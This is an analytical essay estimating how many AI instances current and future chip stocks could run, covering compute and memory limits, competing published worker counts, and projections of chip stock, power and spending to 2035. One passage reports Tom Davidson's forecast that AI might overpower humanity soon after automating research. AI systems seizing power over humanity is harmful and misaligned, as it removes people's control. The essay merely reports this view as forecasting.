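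Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters, and 2 × 7 billion × 100 is 1.4 × 10¹², which matches the published figure. Shiller chose it because small models keep improving and can make up for their size by using tools and databases. But Llama-2 7B can't do a professional's work. A forecaster who uses it to count human-level AIs is assuming that developers will eventually fit that ability into a model of the same size.

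GPT-5 is a more natural benchmark for what capable systems cost to run. Denain, Ho and Sevilla's range of 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token implies 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens a second, one instance performs between 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. An H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 5% to 30% utilisation delivers between 5 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴. The number of instances per chip is therefore between

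5 × 10¹³ ÷ 6 × 10¹³ ≈ 0.8 and 3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹³ = 30.

The middle of both ranges gives about five. This calculation has to use the H100's 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With that peak, the middle of Denain, Ho and Sevilla's ranges gives 20 trillion tokens a day on OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips, close to their estimate of 19 trillion. Applying the same utilisation to the 8-bit peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would wrongly double the count.

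If each instance writes only 10 tokens a second, the same H100 can run between 8 and 300 of them. The chip still produces between 80 and 3,000 tokens a second in total, divided among ten times as many instances. Ten tokens a second is close to a human pace, since Denain, Ho and Sevilla's figure for human thought works out at about 8.

At that pace GPT-5 needs between 10¹² and 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 170 to 1,000 times less than Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain. Part of the gap exists because each GPT-5 token accomplishes less, so GPT-5 uses several times as many tokens on a task as a person's thinking would. The brain also sees, moves the body and learns from experience while it thinks. Human-level work may also require less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in which case counts of AI instances that use the brain figure are too low.

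The model figures also leave out the computation an instance needs to process every token of the documents and web pages it reads. For OpenAI's services in 2024, AI 2027 assumed one token read for each token written, which doubles the operations per written token. An agent that searches through long files may read many times more than it writes. Chips handle reading more efficiently than writing, because they can process many input tokens at once.

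### Why memory often sets the limit

A chip serving a single user spends most of its time waiting for memory, even with a small model. Llama-2 7B takes up 7 gigabytes (GB) at 8-bit precision, and the chip has to read all of it again for each token. An H100 reads about 3,600 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 510 tokens a second for that user. The arithmetic for those tokens takes 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than half a percent of the chip's 8-bit peak.

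Operators reduce the waiting by batching, which means serving many conversations at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every conversation in the batch. Each conversation also needs its own key-value (KV) cache, where the chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation to write each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip has to read it again for every token. A chip can therefore run out of memory, or reach the limit of how fast it can read memory, while most of its arithmetic units are idle. Large models make this harder because their parameters take up more memory. At 8-bit precision, Llama-3 405B's parameters fill 405 GB, which takes five H100s at about 90 GB each.

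AI 2027, a forecast from April 2025, calculates how many copies a company could run by using memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read their memory, rather than FLOP/s. It assumes a specialised inference chip for 2027 with 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, 200 times its bandwidth (720 terabytes, or TB, a second) and 17.8 TB of memory. The chip runs a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4-bit precision. Other uses take up 1.8 TB, leaving 11 TB for the caches.

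AI 2027 calculates that this leaves room for 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens each on one chip. To add a token to every conversation, the chip reads the parameters and all the caches, about 16 TB, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips could then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Operators who want speed could instead spread one model over ten chips and serve only ten conversations. Each step then reads 5.3 TB at a combined 7,200 TB a second, which allows about 1,350 tokens a second for each copy, but the thousand chips run only 1,000 copies.

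In the GPT-5 calculation, making each instance ten times slower allowed ten times as many to run, and total output stayed the same. But because of memory limits, running instances faster reduces total output, so each token takes more chip time. In AI 2027's example, the fast arrangement runs each copy 30 times faster but has 440 times fewer copies, so it produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

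The figure of 440 conversations looks ten times too high. A standard cache stores two numbers for each token, in each layer of the model, for each unit of the model's width. AI 2027 assumes 250 layers and a width of 50,000, so a 20,000-token conversation needs

2 × 50,000 × 250 × 20,000 = 5 × 10¹¹ numbers,

or 250 GB at 4 bits each. Only 44 such caches fit into 11 TB. Developers have ways to shrink the cache, for instance by letting parts of the model share entries, and these could make up the difference, but the published calculation doesn't include them. At 440 conversations the arithmetic would become a limit too. If the model used all its parameters for each token, 440 conversations at 45 tokens a second would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the chip's entire 4-bit peak, whereas 44 would take a tenth of it.

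Long contexts make memory even more important. An agent that keeps a million tokens of notes, code and past steps in its context needs 50 times as much cache as in AI 2027's example. The imagined chip could hold only eight such agents with the smaller cache that AI 2027's count implies, and none with the standard cache.

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, can read about 22 TB a second from memory, compared with about 8 for the B200. AI 2027 had predicted that a chip in wide use in 2027 would read 19.2 TB a second. Sharma points out that Rubin's peak operations per unit of energy are not clearly better than its predecessor's, and attributes much of its advantage in inference to memory bandwidth and faster links between chips. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, has 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but only about half the memory, which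 suits it to running a small number of very fast instances.

Memory also complicates the brain benchmark. Sharma estimates that the brain stores about 10¹⁵ bytes, based on the number of synapses and the number of distinguishable states each can take. Storing that much would take about 11,000 H100s, even though one H100 matches Carlsmith's figure for the brain's speed. An AI may need less storage than a brain, but a count based on FLOP/s alone establishes little because it ignores memory.

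### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Software improvements keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires. Developers train small models on the output of large ones (distillation), store parameters at lower precision and activate fewer of them for each token. AI 2027 estimates that in 2024 OpenAI served its customers on an average of 75,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, enough for about 800 trillion GPT-4o tokens over the year. That is around 300 billion operations per token, in the middle of the estimated range for GPT-5, a far more capable model released in August 2025. Both figures are rough estimates by outsiders, but they suggest that OpenAI improved its main model a great deal without using much more computation per token.

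AI 2027 projects that in 2027 the most intelligent model will shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming much more capable. The projection assumes that AI does most of the research, so it isn't evidence about what ordinary progress would achieve.

But developers are using more tokens on each task. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and AI 2027 assumed eight reasoning tokens for each answer token when it estimated how much researchers would use these models. It also guessed that OpenAI's daily output rose from about 400 billion to 1.6 trillion tokens with the release of its first reasoning models in late 2024. Agents use even more tokens because they work through many steps and check their results. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software work that takes a human an hour, and writing that many at 100 tokens a second takes between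 17 minutes and almost three hours.

As AI takes on harder work, the computation per task could rise much further. *GATE* assumes that the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power to run as the easiest. It also assumes that developers can use more computation at run time to make up for less in training, over a range of about two orders of magnitude. If developers first reach AGI by using a lot of computation for each task, early AGI could need up to a hundred times as much computing power to run as a later version with the same ability and more training.

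As operations per token fall, each instance needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more instances. As tokens per task rise, an instance running at a given speed needs the same computing power but takes longer to finish each task. If operations per token fell tenfold while tokens per task rose tenfold, the world's chips could run ten times as many instances but would complete tasks at the same rate.

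Over a decade, the assumed rate of efficiency improvement matters as much as the assumed growth in chips. As an invented example, if the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, the number of instances would multiply by 38 over nine years. At a factor of 3 a year, it would multiply by almost 20,000. The faster rate would apply only if developers kept using models of the same ability. If they spent the savings on larger models, the computation needed for a frontier instance could stay the same, as it roughly did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

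### What counts as one instance

AI 2027's thousand chips all hold the same model. Someone counting distinct models would find one, someone counting models loaded into memory would find 1,000, and someone counting conversations would find 440,000. (AI 2027 uses "instance" for a loaded model and "copy" for a conversation, so its copies are the instances of the identity.)

Counting conversations is a good way to measure how much AI is at work, because each conversation has its own context and task and no access to the others. Counting by hardware works badly because a chip processes a whole batch of conversations together, and an operator can move a conversation to different chips halfway through. Shiller raises this difficulty and counts individuals by the roles they fill for people, such as a friend or an assistant. If one model on one cluster talks to a hundred people as a hundred different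 virtual friends, he counts a hundred individuals.

A count by role includes AI systems that are idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. Since a week has 168 hours, chips that can run a million instances at once could serve up to 28 million virtual friends, or fewer if most people want to talk in the evening. Two forecasters who agree about the chips and the models could therefore report populations that differ by a factor of 28, because one counts roles and the other counts instances running at once.

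When agents create other agents, instances can outnumber assistants. If a user asks an agent to research a market, it might start ten sub-agents, each with its own context, to look into different competitors. The user has one assistant, but up to eleven instances are running. While the main agent waits for the results, it generates no text and needs no computation, although its cache still occupies memory somewhere. An operator can also copy a context partway through a task, let four versions continue separately and keep the best result, so one instance becomes four and then one again.

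When estimating how many instances chips can run, we can handle these cases by counting every context in which a model is producing tokens at a given moment, including sub-agents and discarded attempts, because computing power limits that number. This count doesn't settle which contexts are separate individuals for moral purposes, and a sub-agent that exists for two minutes and returns a paragraph is a hard case.

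Shiller considers measuring the total amount of computation instead, which requires no decision about where one individual ends and another begins. But a count of operations means little until someone decides how many make up a mind. He also tries weighting each system by how many hours it runs and how strongly it shows traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence. With this weighting, video game characters, which are numerous but exist only briefly, count for much less than they would in a simple headcount, while virtual friends and robot pets dominate his median projection.

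## How many instances today's chips could run

Shiller counts virtual friends and video game characters, but most forecasters estimate how much work the world's chips could do. Three estimates from 2025 and 2026 are similar, at 7 million, 8 million and 6.8 million workers, but only by coincidence. The first covers only OpenAI's chips, while the others cover the world's, and the number of workers per H100e falls from about 15 in the first to 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

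### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla, begins with the number of tokens GPT-5 writes in a day, which they worked out in two ways. One starts from the 480,000 H100e that OpenAI used for inference. After allowing for low utilisation, they calculated that these chips do about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for between

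10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 trillion and 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 100 trillion

tokens a day. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic, or 4-bit on chips that support it, and the middle of the range is then about 40 trillion. At 16-bit speed the same chips would write about 20 trillion.

The other way starts from ChatGPT's traffic. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which suggested around 4 billion a day by September. Denain, Ho and Sevilla assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, and that software developers who pay to use OpenAI's models directly add a quarter as many tokens again. That gives

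4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption of 4,000 tokens per message. That is about 3,000 words, far more than most people see in a reply, so the figure only makes sense if it includes a lot of hidden reasoning. At 1,000 tokens per message, the total would be about 5 trillion. Denain, Ho and Sevilla combined the two methods to get a median of 19 trillion. As a check, they noted that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, though that count probably includes input as well as output.

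Those 19 trillion tokens equal the work of 80 million people if converted at the speed of human thought, or 2.4 million to 24 million if converted using METR's software tasks. Neither conversion suits every kind of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it, so the METR tasks would understate how much translation it can do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla therefore combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million people. That is almost exactly the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, so including human thinking speed mainly raised the upper end of the 90% interval, to 300 million.

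Dividing OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives a little over 100,000 brains. Denain, Ho and Sevilla describe this as around 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million digital workers, but their figures give a factor of about 70. Part of the gap arises because the brains run all day and each digital worker runs for only eight hours. Counted in eight-hour shifts, the brains equal about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. The rest arises because each digital worker uses roughly 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s during its shift, compared with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for a brain.

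Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. They would also be cheap. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimate that GPT-5 can do an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer earns $50 to $100 for it.

### Workers per chip

Milkweed's *Compute as People* works from prices instead of operations. In METR's tests, $80 of model use at the developers' list prices did work that takes people about 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. That was about half the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for an hour, so half an hour of H100 time replaces an hour of expert labour. Milkweed calculated that if all 4 million H100e in Epoch AI's early Nvidia-only count for the end of 2024 ran AI models, they would do 8 million hours of expert work every hour. The world has around 1 billion knowledge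 workers, so even AI that could do all their work would have added the equivalent of only about 1% more workers.

Both prices include a profit margin, and the margins affect the count in opposite directions. If developers charge twice what the chips cost them, an expert hour takes a quarter of an hour of H100 time and the count doubles. If an H100 really costs $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 pays for two hours and the count falls to a quarter.

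01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay that Bojie Li wrote in March 2026, builds its estimate from servers. Li's digital employee is an agent that writes 100 tokens a second without stopping, for 40 hours a week. He started from a world stock equal to 6 million of Nvidia's H200, which has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory, and assumed that owners use 60% of it for inference. A server with eight of these chips produces about 3,000 tokens a second at its peak. Li halved that, because a commercial service keeps spare capacity for busy periods, so each server supports 15 employees:

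6 million × 0.6 ÷ 8 × 15 ≈ 6.8 million.

The table shows how much the per-chip estimates differ, and how much closer they get once they count the same thing. The last column counts only inference chips and assumes they run around the clock, in three eight-hour shifts.

| Estimate | Workers | Chips (H100e) | Workers per H100e, as published | Workers per inference H100e, three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
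| Epoch AI, OpenAI only | 7 million | 480,000, all for inference | 15 | 15 |
| Milkweed, world | 8 million | 4 million, all for inference | 2 | 6 |
| Li, world | 6.8 million | 6 million, 60% for inference | 1.1 | 5.6 |

Working hours account for the largest difference between the estimates. Denain, Ho and Sevilla divided a whole day's tokens by the number a person gets through in eight hours, so each chip's output counts for three shifts. Milkweed compared the work done in one hour with the number of people who hold jobs, which leaves out the other two shifts. Li counted agents working at the same moment, and in his calculation nobody else uses their chips at night.

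Most of the remaining difference between Li's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from utilisation. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI got about 460 tokens a second from each H100e, while Li's imply 190. If Li had not held half the capacity in reserve, his figure would be 375. Tokens per worker add little to the difference, because Li assumes 2.9 million in an eight-hour day and Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million.

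They matter more for Milkweed. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, the METR tasks cost $1 to $10 per hour of human work, with a midpoint of about $3. Milkweed's figure of $6 per hour came from earlier tests with earlier models, so it allows about half as many workers for the same money as the $3 midpoint would.

Li also started from too few chips. Allowing for installation delays, 12 million to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, at least twice his 6 million. One of his own cross-checks also suggests an undercount. He estimated that about 10 gigawatts of electricity was available for running language models and that one digital employee uses 650 watts, which gives 15.4 million employees. At his ratio of 15 employees to eight chips, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million inference chips, but he counted only 3.6 million. Li concluded that chips were scarcer than power,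 but undercounting the chips would produce the same gap. His other cross-check divided the AI companies' combined revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the list price of an agent's tokens. At the leading models' prices, that revenue would pay for 5 million to 9 million employees, a figure that reflects customer spending more than chip capacity.

Between 26 million and 34 million H100e were probably in operation at the end of September 2026. If owners used half of 30 million for inference, those 15 million would support about 85 million workers at Li's ratio and 220 million at Epoch AI's, equal to 8% to 22% of the world's knowledge workers. That is roughly 30 million to 70 million instances running at once, if each writes 100 tokens a second. These totals assume that the models of late 2026 need as much computation per token as those behind the two ratios. If the best agents now need ten times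 as much, the totals would be a tenth as large.

### Reusing a training cluster

Before outsiders had good figures for companies' inference chips, forecasters used a model's training cluster, the chips it was trained on, to estimate how many copies could run. Once training ends, the company can run copies of the model on the same chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4 in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

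Outsiders had estimated that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Davidson assumed that this took four months, so the cluster did about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. To find the cost of running the model, he used Chinchilla scaling, a finding that training works best with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations to train. Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives N = 500 billion, and running such a model takes two operations per parameter, or 10¹² per token. The cluster could therefore write

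3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3 million tokens a second,

which is 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Davidson pointed out that the cluster couldn't store 300,000 separate sets of parameters. It didn't need to, because one set can serve many tasks.

The number of copies depends only on how much text the company trained on, how long the training took and how fast each copy runs. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as writing one, whatever the model's size, so a cluster that has trained on 10 trillion tokens in four months could write 30 trillion tokens in the next four. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the model before. Each step multiplies the training computation by 100 and the computation per token by 10, so the number of copies rises tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

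The calculation assumes that chips achieve the same share of their peak speed in inference as in training. They usually achieve less in inference because they spend more time waiting for memory, so the calculation overestimates the number of copies.

Davidson used the number to argue that progress could become very fast. He supposed that each token from GPT-6 would be worth a tenth of a second of an average OpenAI researcher's thought. OpenAI's research workforce would then grow from hundreds of people to the equivalent of tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. He guessed that AI could be able to overpower humanity less than a year later.

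Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a more aggressive forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI by 2027 and thought companies' inference chips could by then run many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people. Soon afterwards, he thought, the copies could run at more than ten times human speed. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token roughly constant as models improved, noting that GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. Under that assumption, a cluster 10,000 times as large could run 10,000 times as many copies, compared with 100 times as many under Davidson's. Aschenbrenner also put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, compared with Davidson's 600, so each copy counted as more people.

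Later in 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that by about 2027 the cluster that trained a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He published less of his reasoning than Davidson or Aschenbrenner did. He based the speed on the models of the time, which could write a page in about 20 seconds, and expected the slowdown from larger models to keep cancelling out the speedup from faster chips.

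These forecasts predicted the hardware better than they predicted what the copies could do. Davidson assumed that running GPT-5 would take 10¹³ operations per token. Epoch AI's estimate for the released model is 17 to 100 times lower, so Aschenbrenner's assumption of constant costs came closer. In 2025, OpenAI processed 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million a second. At Davidson's 10 tokens a second per copy, that is 22 million copies, seven times his figure, although OpenAI was using its inference chips and not only a training cluster. At 100 tokens a second, ten times Davidson's human pace, it is about 2 million instances, which is already within the low end of what Amodei expected for 2027.

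Each token replaced less human work than Davidson had assumed. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of a person's work, so each token replaced between 0.004 and 0.036 seconds of work. At that rate, the 22 million copies did the work of 800,000 to 8 million people at any moment, and only on tasks that GPT-5 could complete.

The very rapid progress that Davidson thought possible has not arrived either. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a review in which METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they thought the pace could increase further. They also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models, so the condition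 in Davidson's argument remains unmet.

### Agents at work in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish how many agents they run themselves. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is about three times the roughly 10,000 people who work at all the leading AI companies combined, and the agents can work nights and weekends.

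The 30,000 agents need few chips. At 100 tokens a second each, they would take up about 16,000 H100e at Li's ratio, or about 0.05% of the chips running worldwide, and they write more slowly than that whenever they wait for a program to finish. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the agents made more than 1 billion decisions that month, about one per agent every 80 seconds, and that a monitoring program screened each decision before the agent could act.

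A staff study that Anthropic published in October also measured hours. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at the company worked more total hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct themselves were working six times as many hours as those employees. The agents' hours consist of computation and tool use, and nobody has shown how much useful work they contained, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the study.

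People often limit how much agents can do. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of a session waiting for an employee to answer a question, approve a step or give new instructions. If the 30,000 included waiting agents, only about 6,000 would be producing anything at a given moment. Anthropic estimates that members of some teams would need more than half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

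Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

We can use these sums to test the price-based conversion. At Milkweed's $6 per expert hour, $600 would buy 100 hours of expert work, equivalent to 12 full-time colleagues for each researcher. The measured running time is about a quarter of that, and even it may overstate the help a researcher gets. Some of the difference comes from how agents use tokens. In an earlier METR study that Milkweed cites, agents working for eight hours read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000, or 58 read for each one written. Li assumed that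 reading costs almost nothing, because chips can reuse text they have already processed. The METR runs cost about $123 each, though better reuse would have made them cheaper.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety, which they worked on for more than 800 hours in total at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap Anthropic had set them to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, they spent about 80 hours between them. The agents took ten times as long and closed about four times as much of the gap, so on this measure an hour of agent time achieved less than half as much as an hour of a researcher's. The comparison is rough because the last part of a gap may be harder to close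 than the first. It also covers only one problem, with a clear score, which suits agents that can try something, measure the result and try again.

### Only the tasks AI can do

These estimates count workers only on tasks that current AI can complete. METR's conversion uses only software tasks with known solutions, and Milkweed limited the half-hour figure to tasks that models already solve. Epoch AI points out that no amount of inference would be enough for many other tasks, and the worker counts don't measure how many such tasks there are.

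An instance can also do the work of many people or of less than one, depending on the job. Li estimated that an agent produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person without AI when it writes code or reports through software built for other programs to use. If it has to click through the menus of ordinary office software, it needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person and may be slower. A company that keeps its records in old desktop programs would get much less from the same chips than one with software that agents can control directly.

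Harder work also takes more supervision. Of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Mint reports that Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development in August as work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

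Adding instances does little to speed up the parts of a job that AI can't do. If half of an engineer's day goes to decisions and meetings that AI can't handle, giving the other half to agents can at most double what the engineer gets done, however many agents the company runs.

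## How large the chip stock could be in 2035

Projections of the chip stock in 2035 range from about 100 million H100e to almost a trillion. The largest come from extending recent growth rates for nine more years, which would take more electricity than the world generates and more money than it earns. If the economy grows at its usual pace and AI does not speed up chip production, limits on spending keep the stock between 1 billion and 10 billion H100e.

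About 20 million H100e were running in mid-2026, if a chip takes two quarters to go from sale to operation. At a constant growth rate, the stock in mid-2035 is that number multiplied by the yearly growth factor nine times over. For a factor of 3.3, this gives

20 million × 3.3⁹ ≈ 20 million × 46,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ H100e,

or more than 100 H100e for every person alive. The table compares three growth rates.

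| Growth of the stock per year | H100e in mid-2035 | Electricity | Spending in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 9 × 10¹¹ | 31 TW | $1,700 trillion |
| 2.3× | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 TW | $55 trillion |
| 1.5× | 8 × 10⁸ | 0.03 TW | $0.7 trillion |

The first two rates are Epoch AI's, for all the main makers since 2022 and for Nvidia's chips since 2019. The third is a round number that represents a sharp slowdown. It is a little below the half-century average of about 1.6 for all computers. If chips take only one quarter to install, about 26 million were running in mid-2026, and the stock figures rise by 30%.

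### Electricity

AI 2027 puts the power a data centre needs per H100e at 0.7 kilowatts (kW) in 2026. Shiller estimates that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by around 40% a year. After nine years of that, an H100e would need

0.7 kW ÷ 1.4⁹ ≈ 0.034 kW,

or 34 watts, about as much as a small laptop.

The world generates around 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts (TW). If the chip stock grew 3.3-fold a year, its power demand would pass today's total generation in late 2032 and reach nine times that level in 2035. Even if the world doubled its power supply by 2035, the chips would need more than four times the total, so this growth rate can't last.

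Growth of 2.3 times a year is harder to rule out on electricity alone, because it would take 36% of what the world now generates. For comparison, the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures Sharma uses, expects the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 0.11 TW. Growth of 1.5 times a year would need less than 1% of today's generation.

Both inputs to these estimates are probably too favourable. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kW each. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW for roughly 700,000 H100e, or 1.6 kW each, though its Amazon chips use more energy per operation than Nvidia's newest. The Decoder reported a world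 total of over 10 GW for 15 million H100e, or about 0.7 kW each, but the power figures in Epoch AI's chip database cover only the chips, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much.

Efficiency may also improve more slowly than 40% a year. In AI 2027's table, the power needed per H100e falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 to 0.55 kW in 2027, which means efficiency improves by 24% a year. At that rate an H100e would need about 100 watts in 2035, and a stock growing 2.3-fold a year would need 3.6 TW, slightly more than all the electricity the world now generates. Nvidia's Rubin chips are some evidence for the slower rate, because their peak speed per watt is not clearly better than the previous generation's.

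Power supply could limit the chip stock before 2035. The IEA's projection implies that all data centres together will use about 60 GW more on average in 2030 than in 2024. If AI took all of the increase, and an H100e needed 0.18 kW by mid-2030, that would power about 330 million H100e, enough for the stock to double every year until then. If the power needed per H100e started at 1.1 kW instead of 0.7, the stock could grow 1.8-fold a year. Other forecasters expect data centres' power demand to grow much faster. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI data centres will need 92 GW of additional power by 2027. It also warns that the grid may not be able to supply it, and that gas turbines, which many data-centre builders used to avoid waiting for a grid connection, are sold out.

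### Spending

Money is a tighter limit than electricity. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI, at nearly $1 trillion in 2026, already equals about 3% of US output. If makers sell about 35 million H100e in 2026, each one costs roughly $28,000, including the building, power equipment and network around it. The chips account for about half of that. Deloitte expects AI chip sales of nearly $500 billion in 2026, or about $14,000 per H100e, which is close to what Nvidia's B200 costs per H100e.

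If each dollar spent on data centres buys 30% more computing power every year, as each dollar spent on chips has, the full cost of an H100e will be about $2,700 in 2035. (Buildings and power equipment don't get cheaper in the same way, but a more efficient chip needs less of both.) When a stock grows by a constant factor g, the final year's additions make up 1 − 1/g of the total. For growth of 2.3 times a year that is 57%, or 20 billion H100e, which would cost

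20 billion × $2,700 ≈ $55 trillion,

about half of today's world output. Growth of 3.3 times a year would cost around 15 times world output. Growth of 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for quarterly sales, leads to twice as many chips as 2.3 and fails the same test.

The slowest rate in the table, 1.5 times a year, is too low. Starting from 20 million H100e, the stock would grow by only 10 million in the first year, but makers are already selling about 35 million a year. It would reach 30 million in mid-2027, but between 26 million and 34 million were probably running by the end of September 2026. A constant growth rate applied to the stock misses this because current annual sales are larger than the stock was a year ago.

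A better method is to start from the rate of sales and estimate how much buyers will spend. The next table does this from a stock of 55 million H100e at the end of 2026, assuming that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. It gives two electricity figures, one assuming that an H100e needs 34 watts in 2035 and the other assuming 100 watts.

| Yearly spending on AI data centres | H100e sold by the end of 2035 | Electricity (GW) |
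|---|---|---|
| Falls to $0.5 trillion in 2027 and stays there | 0.8 billion | 30–80 |
| Stays at $1 trillion | 1.5 billion | 50–150 |
| Rises steadily to $2 trillion in 2035 | 2.5 billion | 90–250 |
| Rises steadily to $5 trillion in 2035 | 5.2 billion | 180–520 |
| Grows 70% a year to 2029, then stays at $4.9 trillion | 7 billion | 240–700 |

Even if spending never grew again, the world would have nearly 30 times as many H100e at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2026. Most would date from the last few years of that period, when each dollar would buy the most computing power. Retiring every chip after five years would lower the totals by 10% to 25%.

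Five trillion dollars a year is about what the world now spends on all information technology, according to Shiller. Buyers would need AI revenue to pay for an investment that large. The largest cloud companies already put most of their operating profits into data centres, so they can't fund much more growth from their existing businesses.

The totals depend heavily on how fast chips improve. With spending fixed at $1 trillion, improvement of 20% a year instead of 30% would give 0.9 billion H100e. At 55% a year, Nordhaus's average for the second half of the 20th century, the total would be 5 billion. That range is nearly as wide as the range between halving today's spending and raising it fivefold.

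### Why the leading labs can grow faster for a while

The computing power of the leading AI companies has been growing faster than the world's stock. The electrical power of OpenAI's data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and because newer chips do more per watt, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. The world's stock grew threefold in 2025, and OpenAI grew faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

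Growth of this kind doesn't always need new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has around 300,000 H100e, increasing its own computing power by reducing xAI's. Competition for existing chips also raised rental prices by about 30% in the first months of that year.

Epoch AI gives an example of how long this could continue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total.

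The limit comes sooner if other companies are doing the same. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. These total 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. If these five companies increased their joint share by a third each year, they would have all the world's chips in about 2.5 to 3.5 years.

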